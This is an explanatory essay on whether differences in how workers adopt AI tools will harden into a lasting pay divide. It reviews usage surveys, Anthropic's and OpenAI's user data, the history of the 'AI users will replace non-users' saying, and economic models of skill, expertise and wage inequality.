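# Will the gap between workers who adapt to AI tools and those who do not become a lasting economic divide?

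## What adapting to AI means, and what would make a gap lasting

Generative AI tools produce text, software code, images or analysis from instructions in ordinary language. They spread quickly but unevenly after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that 45% of US workers used them for their jobs in May 2026, and that within most occupations fewer than half did. Opinions differ on whether this unevenness will matter for long. Workers who start early may pull further ahead, or the tools may help weaker workers most and so narrow the differences between people. A third possibility is that personal skill with AI will matter less than a worker's occupation, career stage and employer, and less than who owns the businesses that profit.

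With the familiar form of AI, the chat assistant, a worker types a question or pastes in a document and reads the reply. The newer form, the agent, carries out a multi-step task with little human direction, for example by writing a program, running it, and fixing what fails. The newsletter Import AI (2026) described a test in which Anthropic's model Opus 4.7 rebuilt a piece of software in 14 hours for $251. The organisations behind the test estimated that a person would need 2 to 17 weeks.

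That test had a clear goal and a result that a computer could check, and most jobs are messier. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running record kept by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, a "two-hour task" is one that takes two hours for someone new to the project, such as a freelancer. An experienced employee might need less time. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on the everyday work of the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. At OpenAI, agents now handle well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. So a good deal still depends on how well a person uses the tool.

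### Access, frequency, skill and job redesign

"Adapting to AI" runs together at least four differences between workers.

Access to AI tools is the most basic requirement for adapting to them. Workers may lack it because their employer forbids the tools, declines to pay for them, or handles data too confidential to put into them. Bick and colleagues suggest that privacy and compliance rules partly explain why clerical workers use AI less than one would expect from their tasks.

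Even among people with access to AI tools, some use them far more than others. OpenAI's research staff all work for the same company and are encouraged to use its products. In mid-August 2026, the median researcher used more than $600 of AI computing a day, at the prices outside customers pay, while the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Fortune (2026) reported that a few users there seemed comfortable running many agents while most used them "sparingly and hesitantly". OpenAI is an extreme case, but these differences suggest that giving everyone the tools won't by itself even out their use.

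AI skill means getting good results from the tools by choosing suitable tasks, giving clear instructions, and checking and using the output. Building AI systems is a separate and much rarer skill. Someone who pastes in every email and sends whatever comes back is a heavy user with little skill. An Italian survey, *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025), gives some reason to treat use and skill as separate gaps. Gender, age, education and income helped predict who used chatbots at all. Among users, those traits had no consistent influence, and productive use was associated with training and skill. Half of the users had received no AI training.

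Finally, some workers redesign their jobs around the tools. They hand over whole stretches of work, run several agents at once, and spend their own time deciding what to try and judging the results. By August, OpenAI's research organisation was getting 3.1 eight-hour days of agent effort for each day of human work. Few employees elsewhere could make such a change alone. A receptionist may become very good with AI but have no authority over how the front desk operates, so whether workers can redesign their jobs depends partly on their employer.

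*Learning to Adopt Generative AI* (Ma et al., 2024) uses a related scheme with three layers: access, capability and outcome. Outcomes such as productivity are better kept separate here because they are what needs explaining. Surveys often don't separate the other two layers. Bick and colleagues ask workers whether they use generative AI for their job, and a "yes" covers both someone who tried it on one report and someone who has rebuilt a whole job around it. A result about "AI users" therefore may not hold for skilled users.

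### What a lasting divide would need

A gap counts as lasting if workers who were otherwise alike still differ in pay or job security several years after the slower ones had a fair chance to catch up. "Several years" is loose, but it rules out a season of better bonuses and rules in a different career. Nobody can yet observe such a gap directly. ChatGPT is four years old, and agents that can do a day's work are much newer than that. What researchers can do is test the steps that would have to lead there:

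1. Differences in use or skill persist.
2. Using the tools raises the worker's output.
3. The worker gains pay or security from the extra output, and the benefit does not all go to the employer or the customer.
4. The advantage survives once other workers learn and the tools change.

One possible reason differences persist, even though the tools respond to plain language, is what Ma et al. call the "belief trap". People who underrate a tool don't use it, so they never get the experience that would correct their opinion. In Ma et al.'s simulations, training programmes made the trap less of a problem.

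Using AI more does not always raise output, either. Brookings, a Washington think tank, reviewed the research and found that most productivity studies report benefits, with notable exceptions. In one study, AI made software developers slower. In another, consultants who relied on it for tasks beyond its abilities did worse work.

Even a real gain in output may never reach the worker. If AI raises a worker's output by 20% and the employer passes on a quarter of the gain, pay rises by 5%. If every competing firm has the same tools, prices may fall and customers may get most of the benefit. The employer might also expect more work. Brookings cites a study by Jiang and colleagues that linked exposure to AI with longer working hours and lower employee satisfaction. Job security can also improve without a rise in pay, since a firm making cuts might keep its best AI users without paying them more.

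The final step is the hardest to judge from early data because an early user's advantage can last in two ways. They may stay better at the work, or they may use a temporary lead to gain something they can keep even if others catch up, such as a senior post.

All four steps must hold for differences in adapting to produce a lasting divide, and a weak step reduces the effect of every step after it. A divide could also open if employers stopped hiring for an entire occupation, which could hurt even workers who had adapted well to AI.

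### A worked example of catching up

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that after *m* months of use, AI has raised a worker's output by

20% × (1 − e^(−m/6)),

where e is the constant 2.718. The formula describes fast learning that levels off: the gain is about 13% after six months and creeps towards 20% after that. Ana starts at once. Ben, who is identical in every other way, starts a year later.

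| Months since Ana started | Ana's gain in output | Ben's gain in output | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 17.3% | 0% | 17.3 |
| 24 | 19.6% | 17.3% | 2.3 |
| 36 | 20.0% | 19.6% | 0.3 |

Once Ben begins, the gap halves about every four months. Ana's head start adds up to 2.4 months of ordinary output over their whole careers. If pay followed output, the pay gap would be almost gone by the end of the third year.

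Now suppose that during the first year the firm has one senior post to fill, at 10% more pay. It promotes Ana, whose output is visibly higher, and the post is then closed to Ben. The skill gap lasts about two years, and by month 36 the two are almost equally productive. Ana still earns 10% more, though, and the pay gap has no obvious end. After ten years in the post, she will have earned an extra year of Ben's salary.

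The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If Ben never starts, the output gap settles at 20 points and stays there. If another senior post opens in month 30, Ben competes for it on nearly equal terms and may close the pay gap. The formula also assumes that the tools don't change, but they do. If a new generation of tools made everyone start learning from scratch, Ana's lead in skill would disappear at once, but if experience with the old tools made the new ones quicker to learn, she would get a fresh lead with every generation. We need evidence to tell which of these cases is closest to the truth.

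### How researchers test these steps

The cleanest test is a randomised experiment. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, the newer Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave everyone eight hours to make the same program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because the assignment was random, more talented participants were no more likely to get the better model, although in a small group more of them could still end up with it by luck. The study was a pilot on a single task, and like most experiments of its kind it measured output, not pay, let alone pay several years later. It does illustrate how much a change of tool can matter. A latecomer who starts with the newer model gets its benefit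 without having used the older one.

Researchers usually can't assign AI to some careers and withhold it from others, so to study its effects on pay and jobs they often use difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in one group with the change in a comparison group. If pay rises 6% at firms that adopt AI and 4% at similar firms that don't, the estimated effect is two percentage points. This estimate is right only if pay would have risen equally in both groups without AI. Brookings describes a case where this kind of assumption is doubtful. Iscenko and Millet found that job advertisements fell more in occupations exposed to AI, but the fall began in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. They argue that rising interest rates fit the timing better.

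Selection complicates comparisons between individual workers, because people who take up AI early may already be more ambitious, more able or better placed, and might have done better than others even without it. Bick and colleagues met this problem when they asked whether experience with AI leads people to use it more widely. Workers who had already been using it six months earlier applied it to about 0.4 more tasks than newer users did, out of an average of 4.7 tasks per worker. They may have learned from experience, or they may have been keener all along.

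To separate learning from keenness, the study uses differences in AI use that come from workers' duties rather than their own enthusiasm. Within the same broad occupation, some people have other duties for which AI is widely used. They were also more likely to use AI on their remaining tasks. When the mix of duties raised a worker's AI use across other tasks by ten percentage points, the chance of using AI on the task in question rose by about five. This favours learning over keenness as the explanation, provided that keen users don't seek out jobs with that mix of duties.

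Many studies of jobs have no data on who uses AI, so they rely on exposure scores, which rate occupations by how many of their tasks AI could do. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the most widely cited set was made. In 2023 a team led from OpenAI had human and AI judges mark the work tasks that a language model could help complete in half the time or less, with no loss of quality. An occupation's score is the share of its tasks that were marked. The scores reflect what the judges thought was feasible with the models of early 2023. When other researchers repeated this with three newer models as judges, average exposure differed 3.6-fold.

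Exposure is also a poor guide to use. Based on the 2023 exposure scores, Bick and colleagues would have expected 54% of receptionists and information clerks to use generative AI at work, but 7.6% did. For construction equipment operators, the scores predicted 20%, but 61% reported using it. Figures for single occupations may rest on few respondents, so these two examples are weak evidence, but the broader pattern is firmer. A worker's exact occupation accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in who uses AI, and the exposure scores capture about half of that. A fall in pay in highly exposed occupations therefore wouldn't show whether the AI users in those occupations lost more or less than colleagues who didn't use AI.

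## The case that early users' advantage will grow

Some people think that workers who took up AI early have more than a temporary lead, because the lead itself brings them better work and more practice. Axios' *Behind the Curtain — America's next class war*, a column from March 2026, presents a strong version of this view, describing "a skills gap hardening into a class gap". The column divides experienced AI users from newcomers and argues that casual users are at risk from more skilled colleagues, whatever their role or level. It also says that anyone can still join the experienced group by experimenting with the tools. Whether the gap becomes a lasting class divide therefore depends largely on how long that remains possible.

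A milder version of this view is the popular saying that you won't lose your job to AI but to someone who uses it.

### Where the saying came from

It is unclear who first said that workers who use AI will replace those who don't. Two versions date from 2017, five years before ChatGPT. Brynjolfsson and McAfee, two MIT researchers, ended *The Business of Artificial Intelligence* by predicting that over the next decade "managers who use AI will replace those who don't". Harvard Business Review had published the article by 2 August 2017, when Low (2017) quoted from it in *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Be the Business Technology of the Future*. The other version is about radiologists. Curtis Langlotz, a professor of radiology at Stanford, told Book (2024) that it began as a tweet in 2017, when many people feared that AI would replace the whole profession. Langlotz didn't mention the month,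 so the tweet could be older than the article.

The saying caught on in medicine. According to Stanford AIMI's *RSNA 2017*, Langlotz argued for it at the Radiological Society of North America's annual meeting in November 2017. He started from a remark by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who had compared radiologists to a cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff and not yet looked down. By July 2018, *Will artificial intelligence solve the human resource crisis in healthcare?* had extended the idea to medical professionals in general, qualifying it with "probably". Langlotz returned to it in a 2019 editorial, which the society summarised in RSNA's *Will Artificial Intelligence Replace Radiologists?*, and by then the wording had settled: "Radiologists who use AI will replace radiologists who don't".

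Others then applied the line to everyone. The economist Richard Baldwin told the World Economic Forum's *Growth Summit 2023* (2023) that "it's someone using AI who will take your job". In 2024 the AI researcher Andrew Ng put a "maybe" in front of it, according to Slashdot's *AI Won't Replace Human Workers*. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has probably done most to spread it. In a public conversation transcribed in the Milken Institute's *A New Innovation Economy* (2025), he called it "unquestionable" that "you're going to lose your job to somebody who uses AI". Angelo (2026) reported the line again in April, in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says you won’t lose your job to AI*. A month later Huang gave graduates of Carnegie Mellon University a softer version, according to Entrepreneur's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Has a Surprising Message for Graduates*.

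The saying's meaning has changed. Brynjolfsson and McAfee meant managers who rebuild their companies around machine learning, and they said that access to the technology doesn't separate winners from losers. Huang's version covers anyone who uses a chatbot, and his company, Nvidia, benefits if everyone heeds it. In the same answer, Huang also called AI the "greatest opportunity for us to close the technology divide". By his count, about 30 million people can program a computer, whereas anyone can use AI, and people who don't know how can ask it to teach them. So the saying's best-known promoter seems to think the skill is easy to acquire, which makes the saying a warning to people who ignore AI rather than a forecast that late starters will stay behind.

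Radiology has also been a weak test of the saying. In the 2024 interview, Langlotz described rising workloads and a shortage of radiologists. A hospital that can't fill its posts has little reason to dismiss any radiologist, even one who avoids AI.

### How a lead could feed itself

People who expect early users' advantage to grow argue that skill and opportunity reinforce each other. People learn to use AI mainly by using it. They find out which tasks it handles well, how much background information it needs, and which mistakes to look for. As they improve, they try harder and more valuable work, which teaches them things that simple requests would not. Managers notice the results and offer them better projects or a promotion. A better job often brings more tasks that suit AI and more freedom to reorganise them.

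Two accountants might both start by using a chatbot to polish their emails. One never uses it for anything else. The other tries it on a messy set of invoices, notices a made-up payment in the output, and works out a way to check for that kind of error. A year later, the second accountant can safely give the chatbot most of the monthly reconciliation and has time for another client.

*Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) argues that the benefits of early adoption "may be self-reinforcing" if using AI well takes other skills and expertise, and if people can acquire these through use and experimentation. The technology news site VentureBeat wrote that people who experiment widely find more uses for AI and get more done, which "presumably" leads to better reviews, more interesting assignments and faster advancement. The link between getting more done and these career benefits is the part of the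 argument with the least evidence.

The loop has to be fairly strong for an advantage to grow rather than just last. In the earlier example, Ana's learning levelled off and Ben caught up. Suppose instead that every year of use raises a worker's output by another 10%, with no ceiling. Ana started a year before Ben, so she stays 10% ahead. Her percentage lead grows only if she improves faster than he does. If her head start wins her assignments that lift her rate to 12% a year while his stays at 10%, she will be about 29% ahead nine years after he begins. The case therefore requires evidence that early users keep learning, and that they learn faster because they were early, as well as evidence that experienced users do better.

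### Anthropic's study of experienced users

*Learning curves* provides the most detailed evidence on the first half of the loop. Anthropic sampled one million conversations from Claude.ai, its chat site, and another million from the interface developers use to build Claude into their own software, all between 5 and 12 February 2026. An automated system sorted the conversations by task and reported only totals, so nobody had to read individual transcripts. The study then compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with newer users.

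Longer-standing users did more serious things with Claude and were seven percentage points more likely to use it for work. Among people who had signed up a year before, 38% of conversations were personal, compared with 44% among the newest users. Anthropic estimated that the schooling needed to understand a user's prompts rose by almost a year for each year since sign-up. The tasks whose users had, on average, been signed up longest included AI research, revising manuscripts and raising money for a start-up. Newcomers were more common among people who wanted a haiku, a sports score or ideas for party food.

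Experienced users also went back and forth with Claude more, and were much less likely to give one instruction and accept the result. A year earlier, Anthropic had suggested that they might instead hand over more of the work. Their behavior fits the idea that AI skill consists partly of checking and correcting the AI's work.

Choosing the right model is also part of the skill, though the study's data on this cover all users together. People with paid accounts could choose among Claude models, and they used Opus, the most capable and expensive class, for 55% of computing and mathematical tasks but 45% of educational ones. Opus's share of conversations on the chat site rose by 1.5 percentage points for every extra $10 an hour that the matching occupation pays, and its share among developers rose by 2.8 points. Users seem to have some sense of when a better model is worth paying for, although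 students may simply have been more careful with their usage limits.

The result that drew the most attention is that conversations with longer-standing users were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed. Anthropic's summary gives the same result as a "10% higher success rate", which is the relative increase. For example, a rise from 50 to 55 successes per 100 conversations would be an increase of 5 percentage points, or 10%.

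Experienced users might score better just because they bring tasks that are easier for Claude. To check, the researchers compared people only with others doing the same narrowly defined task, such as corporate financial analysis and valuation. The gap shrank to about 3 points. When they also controlled for the model, the type of use and the user's country, the gap was about 4 points.

### Learning or selection

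Differences in the kinds of task explain some of the original gap, but not most of it, and living in a richer country or picking a better model doesn't explain the rest. But these controls can't account for differences in skill between people doing the same kind of task. Two users may both be valuing companies when one is a banker with ten years' experience and the other is a student. If the banker signed up first, the comparison would wrongly attribute the effect of that banking experience to experience with Claude.

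A second problem is that the sample includes only people still using Claude in February, so it leaves out those who gave up. Suppose 100 people sign up and all use Claude equally often. Half have jobs that suit Claude and succeed in 70% of their conversations, the other half succeed in 50%, and nobody improves. The average is 60%. If half of the less successful group quits over six months, the average among the remaining 75 people is 63.3%. A new group with the original mix would still average 60%, so the experienced users would be 3.3 points ahead without having learned anything. That is about the size of the gap Anthropic found after its controls.

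Anthropic raises both possibilities and says its results are consistent with learning by doing but don't prove it. To settle the question, researchers would have to follow the same people from their first week, including those who leave. Bick and colleagues' evidence on workers' duties gives some support to the learning explanation, but it concerns how widely people use AI and doesn't show that they use it better.

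Claude itself judged whether each conversation had succeeded, and it saw only the conversation, not later outcomes such as whether the valuation was right or the client accepted it. Experienced users may state their goals more clearly, which would make success easier to recognise as well as easier to achieve, so the measure could overstate their advantage. But if they bring harder problems within the same category, their true advantage is larger than 4 points.

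The study offers some evidence on whether skill survives a change of tools. Anthropic had released Opus 4.5 only three months before the sample, so everyone in the experienced group had started on older models. If their advantage comes from practice, some of what they learned carried over. The comparison puts everyone with more than six months' use in one group, but Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, told Axios that the effect gets stronger the longer someone has used Claude. That rise could also come from selection, because users who signed up in different years are different people.

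A 4-point difference is small. It amounts to four more successful conversations in every hundred, and there is no information about whether anyone earned more as a result. If this is the start of a class divide, nearly all the growth would have to come from the later parts of the loop, where better results lead to better jobs.

### Catching up between places

The same report has evidence on whether gaps in use are growing, though between US states rather than individual workers. Anthropic calculated how much each state used Claude relative to its working-age population. The top five states' share of this per-person use fell from 30% in August 2025 to 24% in February 2026. The states that started late were catching up, but more slowly than before. Anthropic had previously estimated that states would reach roughly equal use in two to five years, but now estimated five to nine.

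The gap between countries widened slightly. The 20 countries with the highest use per person accounted for 48% of the total, up from 45% in the previous report, which used data from November 2025. Three months is a short time, and the data cover only Claude, so a country could fall behind on this measure because its people prefer another chatbot. Still, the contrast makes sense if late starters catch up with early ones more easily when both share a language, a labour market and many of the same employers.

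Workers who catch up in how much they use AI can still lag in skill and in the value of the work they do with it. Between November and February, personal conversations rose from 35% to 42% of the total on Claude.ai, and the average US wage for the kind of work people did there fell from $49.30 an hour to $47.90. This was partly because programmers moved to other Anthropic products and partly because newcomers arrived with everyday questions. A state or an office could reach average use through everyday questions and still get less out of AI than others do. People who expect the gap to grow can therefore accept that use will even out while maintaining that differences in what people do with AI will persist.

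### Heavy and typical users at the same companies

Colleagues who all have the same AI tool also differ widely in how much they use it. VentureBeat described an OpenAI report on the company's business customers, which covers more than a million organisations. In that report, workers at the 95th percentile of ChatGPT use sent six times as many messages as the median employee at the same companies, and 17 times as many messages about coding.

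Comparing people within the same company removes differences in access but not in duties. A programmer has more reason to ask a chatbot about code than a receptionist does, even if both are equally keen to use one. Comparing people with the same job title partly avoids this problem, and the spread is still wide. Among data analysts, the heaviest users turned to ChatGPT's data analysis tool 16 times as often as the median analyst.

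The number of messages is also a poor measure of skill. Someone who needs six attempts to get a usable answer sends more messages than someone who gets it in one, and a single instruction to an agent can start hours of work. A ratio from one period doesn't show whether the gap is growing, which would require measuring the same workers repeatedly.

In OpenAI's survey, workers who used ChatGPT for about seven kinds of task said it saved them five times as much time as those who used it for four. Three-quarters of respondents said they could now do things they couldn't do before, such as programming or automating spreadsheets. If people do move into new kinds of work this way, they are gaining something more lasting than speed. But these are customers' own estimates, and wider use may not be the reason some saved more time. People whose jobs happen to suit AI will both find more uses for it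 and save more time.

One objection is that AI should narrow gaps, since several of the studies OpenAI cites find that it helps weaker workers most. The report does suggest a good reply, which is that this may hold only among people who use AI regularly, as VentureBeat points out. If the tools lifted an office's weaker users almost to the level of the best, while a third of the staff barely used them, differences among users would shrink but the gap between users and everyone else would grow. The overall effect depends on how many people don't use the tools regularly, and for how long.

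Anthropic and OpenAI both sell AI tools, and the message that workers benefit from practice with them helps sales. The companies' numbers may still be accurate, and Anthropic has released data from its study, but their commercial interest is a reason to give more weight to what they counted than to their conclusions about careers. VentureBeat notes that spreadsheets, email and the internet all created similar divides before nearly everyone used them.

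### When a scarce skill raises pay

In economists' well-developed account of skill-biased technological change, a new technology can widen pay gaps by raising demand for skilled workers relative to others. Anthropic suggests that its results show one way this may already be happening, since early users who do highly skilled work get more out of Claude than later, less technical users.

The pay advantage of a skill also depends on the supply of workers who have it. In *The Race between Education and Technology* (2008), the economists Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz traced pay and schooling in the United States through the twentieth century. Technology kept raising the demand for educated workers, but for much of the century the supply grew even faster, and the pay advantage of education shrank. From about 1980, the growth in education lagged behind demand and the advantage widened again.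 Goldin and Katz attribute this change mainly to the slowdown in education rather than to a sudden burst of technology.

Economists often write the relationship roughly as

growth in relative pay ≈ (growth in relative demand − growth in relative supply) / σ,

where "relative" compares skilled workers with the rest, and σ measures how easily employers can use one group in place of the other. When σ is high, employers simply switch, and pay moves little. Suppose that σ is 2 and that demand for workers with AI skill grows by 10% a year. If the supply of such workers grows by 4%, their relative pay rises by about 3% a year. If the supply grows by 16%, their relative pay *falls* by about 3% a year, even though employers want them more than ever.

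The simplest argument that the gap will grow has a problem, because a skill that people can learn in months should not stay scarce for long. A degree takes years, while Anthropic's "experienced" users needed only six months. A stronger argument is that AI skill is most valuable when combined with knowledge that takes years to build. An experienced tax lawyer can spot a plausible but wrong answer that a novice would pass on to the client, and in some settings experienced workers do gain most from AI. The combination would then be scarce, but much of the reward would be for being a good tax lawyer, and starting with AI in 2023 instead of 2026 would matter less.

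In *Enhancing Worker Productivity Without Automating Tasks*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) built a mathematical model of each of these two kinds of skill. In both models, AI gives workers better tools but takes over no tasks. The first treats AI expertise as human capital, productive knowledge that people acquire as they would a trade. Only workers with this expertise can use AI, and technical progress increases the number of tasks in which it helps. Progress therefore tends to widen pay gaps. But the more people have the expertise, the more the economy gains from each improvement and the less inequality rises. This is similar to Goldin and Katz's race between education and technology, with AI expertise in place of education.

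In the second model, AI tools change which tasks workers can do with their other skills, and workers move towards the tasks that pay best. Tasks with too few workers slow down the rest, so overall productivity depends heavily on them, while pay inequality depends on how many workers crowd into a narrow set of tasks. Because these conditions are separate, better AI can raise productivity while either raising or lowering inequality. A worker who is excellent with AI might still fall behind in pay if the tools let thousands of others do the same work.

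In these models, early users keep gaining only if pay for AI skill holds up as the number of skilled users grows. The models do not establish whether it will. Both also leave out capital, so they cover differences in pay among workers but not how much of the gain goes to the owners of the AI and of the firms that use it.

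## The case that AI narrows differences between workers

People who expect AI to narrow differences between workers make two arguments that are easy to confuse. The first is that AI supplies knowledge and judgement that less skilled workers lack, so they gain most from using it. The second is that as the tools become simpler, people who start late will do as well as people who started early.

Either argument could be right without the other. AI might help a junior lawyer more than a senior partner and still do nothing for a junior who never uses it. Or the tools might become so simple that everyone uses them equally well, which would erase early users' head start. Partners might still gain more from each hour of use than juniors did.

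### Expert work for more people

The MIT economist David Autor made a hopeful version of the expertise argument in *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs* (February 2024). He defines expertise as the knowledge or competence needed for a particular task, and argues that it earns extra pay only when it is both necessary and scarce. Air traffic controllers and school crossing guards both make quick decisions that prevent deadly collisions, but in 2022 the median US controller earned $132,250 and the median crossing guard $33,380. Most controllers could start work as crossing guards tomorrow, while a crossing guard would need years of training to direct aircraft.

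In Autor's history of work, each wave of technology changes which expertise is scarce. Industrial economies needed many bookkeepers, typists and machine operators, who followed exact procedures they could learn with a high-school education. Computers then took over much of this work because they follow explicit rules cheaply and without mistakes. But they couldn't do work that relies on tacit knowledge, the judgement that people gain through practice and can't fully put into words. Doctors, lawyers and managers became more productive as information got cheaper, and their pay rose. Many people who would once have had clerical or factory jobs ended up in low-paid service jobs instead.

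AI might partly reverse this because it learns from examples and so picks up some tacit knowledge. Autor argues that it could let people with sound basic training take on some of the decisions now left to doctors, lawyers, software engineers and professors. For example, an experienced nurse might use it to reach a diagnosis that would otherwise wait for a doctor. Training would still matter, and Autor compares AI to a pneumatic nail gun, which saves a roofer time but can easily injure a hobbyist. If he is right, AI would most help workers in the middle of the skill range, and would do much less for people with no relevant training.

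Autor presents this as a claim about what is attainable, "not a forecast." The claim also assumes AI will mainly advise the people who make decisions. That was a natural assumption in early 2024, but agents now carry out whole tasks. If an agent can reliably make the diagnosis on its own, the hospital may not need either the doctor or the nurse to make it.

### Which tasks the machine takes

Autor's essay describes how more people could do expert work. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) used four decades of computerisation to study what would happen to these workers' pay. They treat an occupation as a bundle of tasks of varying difficulty. A worker must be able to do every task that machines don't, so the hardest remaining task determines who can enter the occupation.

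If a machine takes over the simpler tasks in an occupation, people spend more of their time on the difficult ones, so pay rises and fewer people qualify. If it takes over the expert tasks, more people can do the remaining work, so employment grows and pay falls. These changes are relative to other occupations.

Two kinds of clerk illustrate the difference, though their jobs would have scored alike on a simple measure of exposure because computers took over routine tasks in both.

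| | Accounting clerks | Stock and inventory clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Work that computers took over | Basic bookkeeping | Compiling inventories, computing prices |
| Work that remained | Solving problems, making decisions | Counting, stocking and weighing goods |
| US jobs, 1980 to 2018 | 1.62 million to 1.11 million | 0.54 million to 1.48 million |
| Typical hourly pay after inflation | $13.07 to $18.17 | $14.30 to $12.43 |

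In 1980 inventory clerks earned slightly more than accounting clerks. By 2018 they earned about a third less, but there were almost three times as many of them.

To see whether the pattern was general, Autor and Thompson compared official descriptions of 303 occupations from 1977 and 2018. They measured expertise by how rare and specialised the words in each task description were. When the expertise an occupation required rose by a tenth of a standard deviation over a decade, its pay typically rose by about 1.8% and its employment fell by about 5%, compared with other occupations. They also found that the effect on pay depended on which tasks were routine, since computers were most likely to remove those. Pay tended to fall in occupations where the routine tasks had been the expert ones, and to rise where they had been the simple ones.

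These are averages with many exceptions, and changes in expertise account for only about 4% of the differences in pay growth. Some jobs also don't fit Autor and Thompson's assumption that every occupation keeps some tasks that no machine can do. Telephone operators, for example, nearly disappeared.

AI narrows differences in this way only if it takes over the expert part of a job or makes that part easier. If it writes the routine emails and leaves the difficult negotiations to people, it could affect skilled negotiators the way computers affected accounting clerks, and make the job harder for newcomers to enter.

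### Equal output without equal pay

The example of the inventory clerks also illustrates the main objection to the expertise argument. Suppose, with invented numbers, that specialists earn $60 an hour for reviewing contracts, and that AI lets assistants who earn $25 an hour do it equally well. Assistants move into the work, and the rate falls to $35. The assistants gain $10 an hour, the specialists lose $25, and the pay gap is gone. If enough assistants can do the work, the rate might fall almost to $25, and clients would get nearly all the benefit. Or the specialists might move to negotiations that AI can't help with and keep earning $60, which would leave the pay gap almost as wide as before, even though both groups review contracts equally well.

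In Autor and Thompson's mathematical model, an occupation's pay drops to the level of other jobs that anyone can do once machines have taken over all of its expert tasks. Automation in the model always raises total output and leaves somebody worse off.

One reply is that an occupation's average pay is a poor guide to what happens to individuals. The assistants in the example earn less than contract reviewers used to, but more than they earned before. Autor and Thompson couldn't tell with confidence how much of the fall in pay in their data came from lower pay for the same kind of worker and how much from the arrival of less expert workers. In their model, pay in jobs that anyone can do also rises gradually as automation spreads, because the rest of the economy becomes more productive and needs what those jobs produce.

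New kinds of work can also make expertise scarce again. The MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* summarises research by Autor and three colleagues, who found that people in new kinds of work earn a premium because few others have their expertise. This supports the view that expertise as a whole will keep its value. The finding is less reassuring about inequality, because the people who move into new work may not be those whose old skills lost value.

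To work out whether the newcomers gain more than their competitors lose across the whole labour market, researchers need a model in which workers can change jobs and prices can adjust.

### Augmenting, automating and simplifying tasks

Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, built such a model, in which AI can change a task in three ways. AI augments the task of writing a quarterly sales report, for example, if it makes good and bad writers faster by the same proportion. It automates the task if it produces the report without anyone's help, freeing the worker's time for something else. It simplifies the task if it lowers the skill needed, so that a poor writer can produce a decent report.

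Workers in the model have five kinds of skill: manual, mathematical, social, technical and verbal. Each task requires a certain level of each, on a scale from 1 to 7. A worker who falls short of the requirement is less productive at that task. For a shortfall of *d* points in one skill, productivity is multiplied by

e^(−0.044 × d²),

where 0.044 is an estimate from data on American workers' skills, jobs and pay. Because the shortfall is squared, being two points short is much worse than being one point short. This is what happens when AI lowers a task's requirement by one point:

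| Shortfall before AI | Productivity before | Productivity after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 1 point | 96% | 100% | 5% |
| 2 points | 84% | 96% | 14% |
| 3 points | 67% | 84% | 25% |

So simplification helps the least qualified most, and someone who already met the requirement gains nothing from it.

Workers then choose each year among 93 groups of occupations, weighing the pay, what they would learn on the job, and the cost of switching, which is equivalent to losing 29% of their wage. When AI simplifies an occupation, more people can do it well and some of them move in. The occupation then produces more, which lowers the price of its output and the relative pay of the people already in it. The model therefore accounts for the objection about cheaper expertise.

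To estimate what AI can do, Althoff and Reichardt had several language models rate 19,530 job tasks under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. With moderate progress, AI would save workers about a quarter of their time and could automate 22% of tasks. The most common change in a skill requirement is a drop of one point.

The main measure of inequality is the 90–10 ratio, which is the wage of someone who earns more than 90% of workers divided by the wage of someone who earns more than only 10%. It falls by 13% with slow AI progress, 24% with moderate progress (from about 3 to 2.2) and 33% with rapid progress. Average wages rise in all three scenarios, by 27.6% in the moderate one. The gains are largest near the bottom and almost zero at the 99th percentile, so pay becomes more equal mainly because low earners are paid more.

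Some occupations still do badly. The largest fall in total pay is among financial clerks, a group that includes the accounting clerks who benefited from computers. AI can automate all 12 of telemarketers' tasks, which leaves so little of the job that making it easier to enter does little good.

Radiologists are a more encouraging case. From 2016 to 2024, their employment grew by 23%, compared with an average of 10%, while their pay grew by 30%, compared with an average of 37%. Simplification should produce this combination of faster job growth and slower pay growth, and the model predicts a similar pattern for health practitioners as a whole. But this is one occupation, and demand for scans could have grown for reasons unrelated to AI.

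### What the prediction depends on

Nearly all of the narrowing comes from simplification. When Althoff and Reichardt include only augmentation and automation, inequality rises slightly. But simplification alone lowers average wages by about 3%, because people build less skill when their tasks are easier. Augmentation alone raises average wages by 22%, and automation alone raises them by 8%.

The result therefore depends on whether AI lowers the skill that tasks require, and by how much. The ratings are language models' judgements about future AI, which are a weak basis for an exact number. There is some independent evidence that AI lowers skill requirements. Experiments have often found that less skilled workers gain most from AI. Althoff and Reichardt also found that specialised language in job advertisements became less common after 2022 in the occupations they expected AI to simplify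 most. The relative decline had reached about 0.4 standard deviations by early 2026, with no such trend before 2022. Employers may be asking for less expertise, but they may also have changed how they write advertisements.

The size of the wage gain is less certain than its direction. An earlier version of the paper estimated the average gain at 21%, according to Fox Business's *AI raises average wages by 21% and 'substantially reduces' wage inequality*.

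Several other assumptions favour workers. The model has no unemployment, so a telemarketer whose job disappears moves straight into another occupation. Employers compete for workers and pay them the full value of what they add. The model therefore assumes that workers get paid for their extra output, which is one of the steps a lasting divide depends on. It also covers only wages, not the income of business owners and investors.

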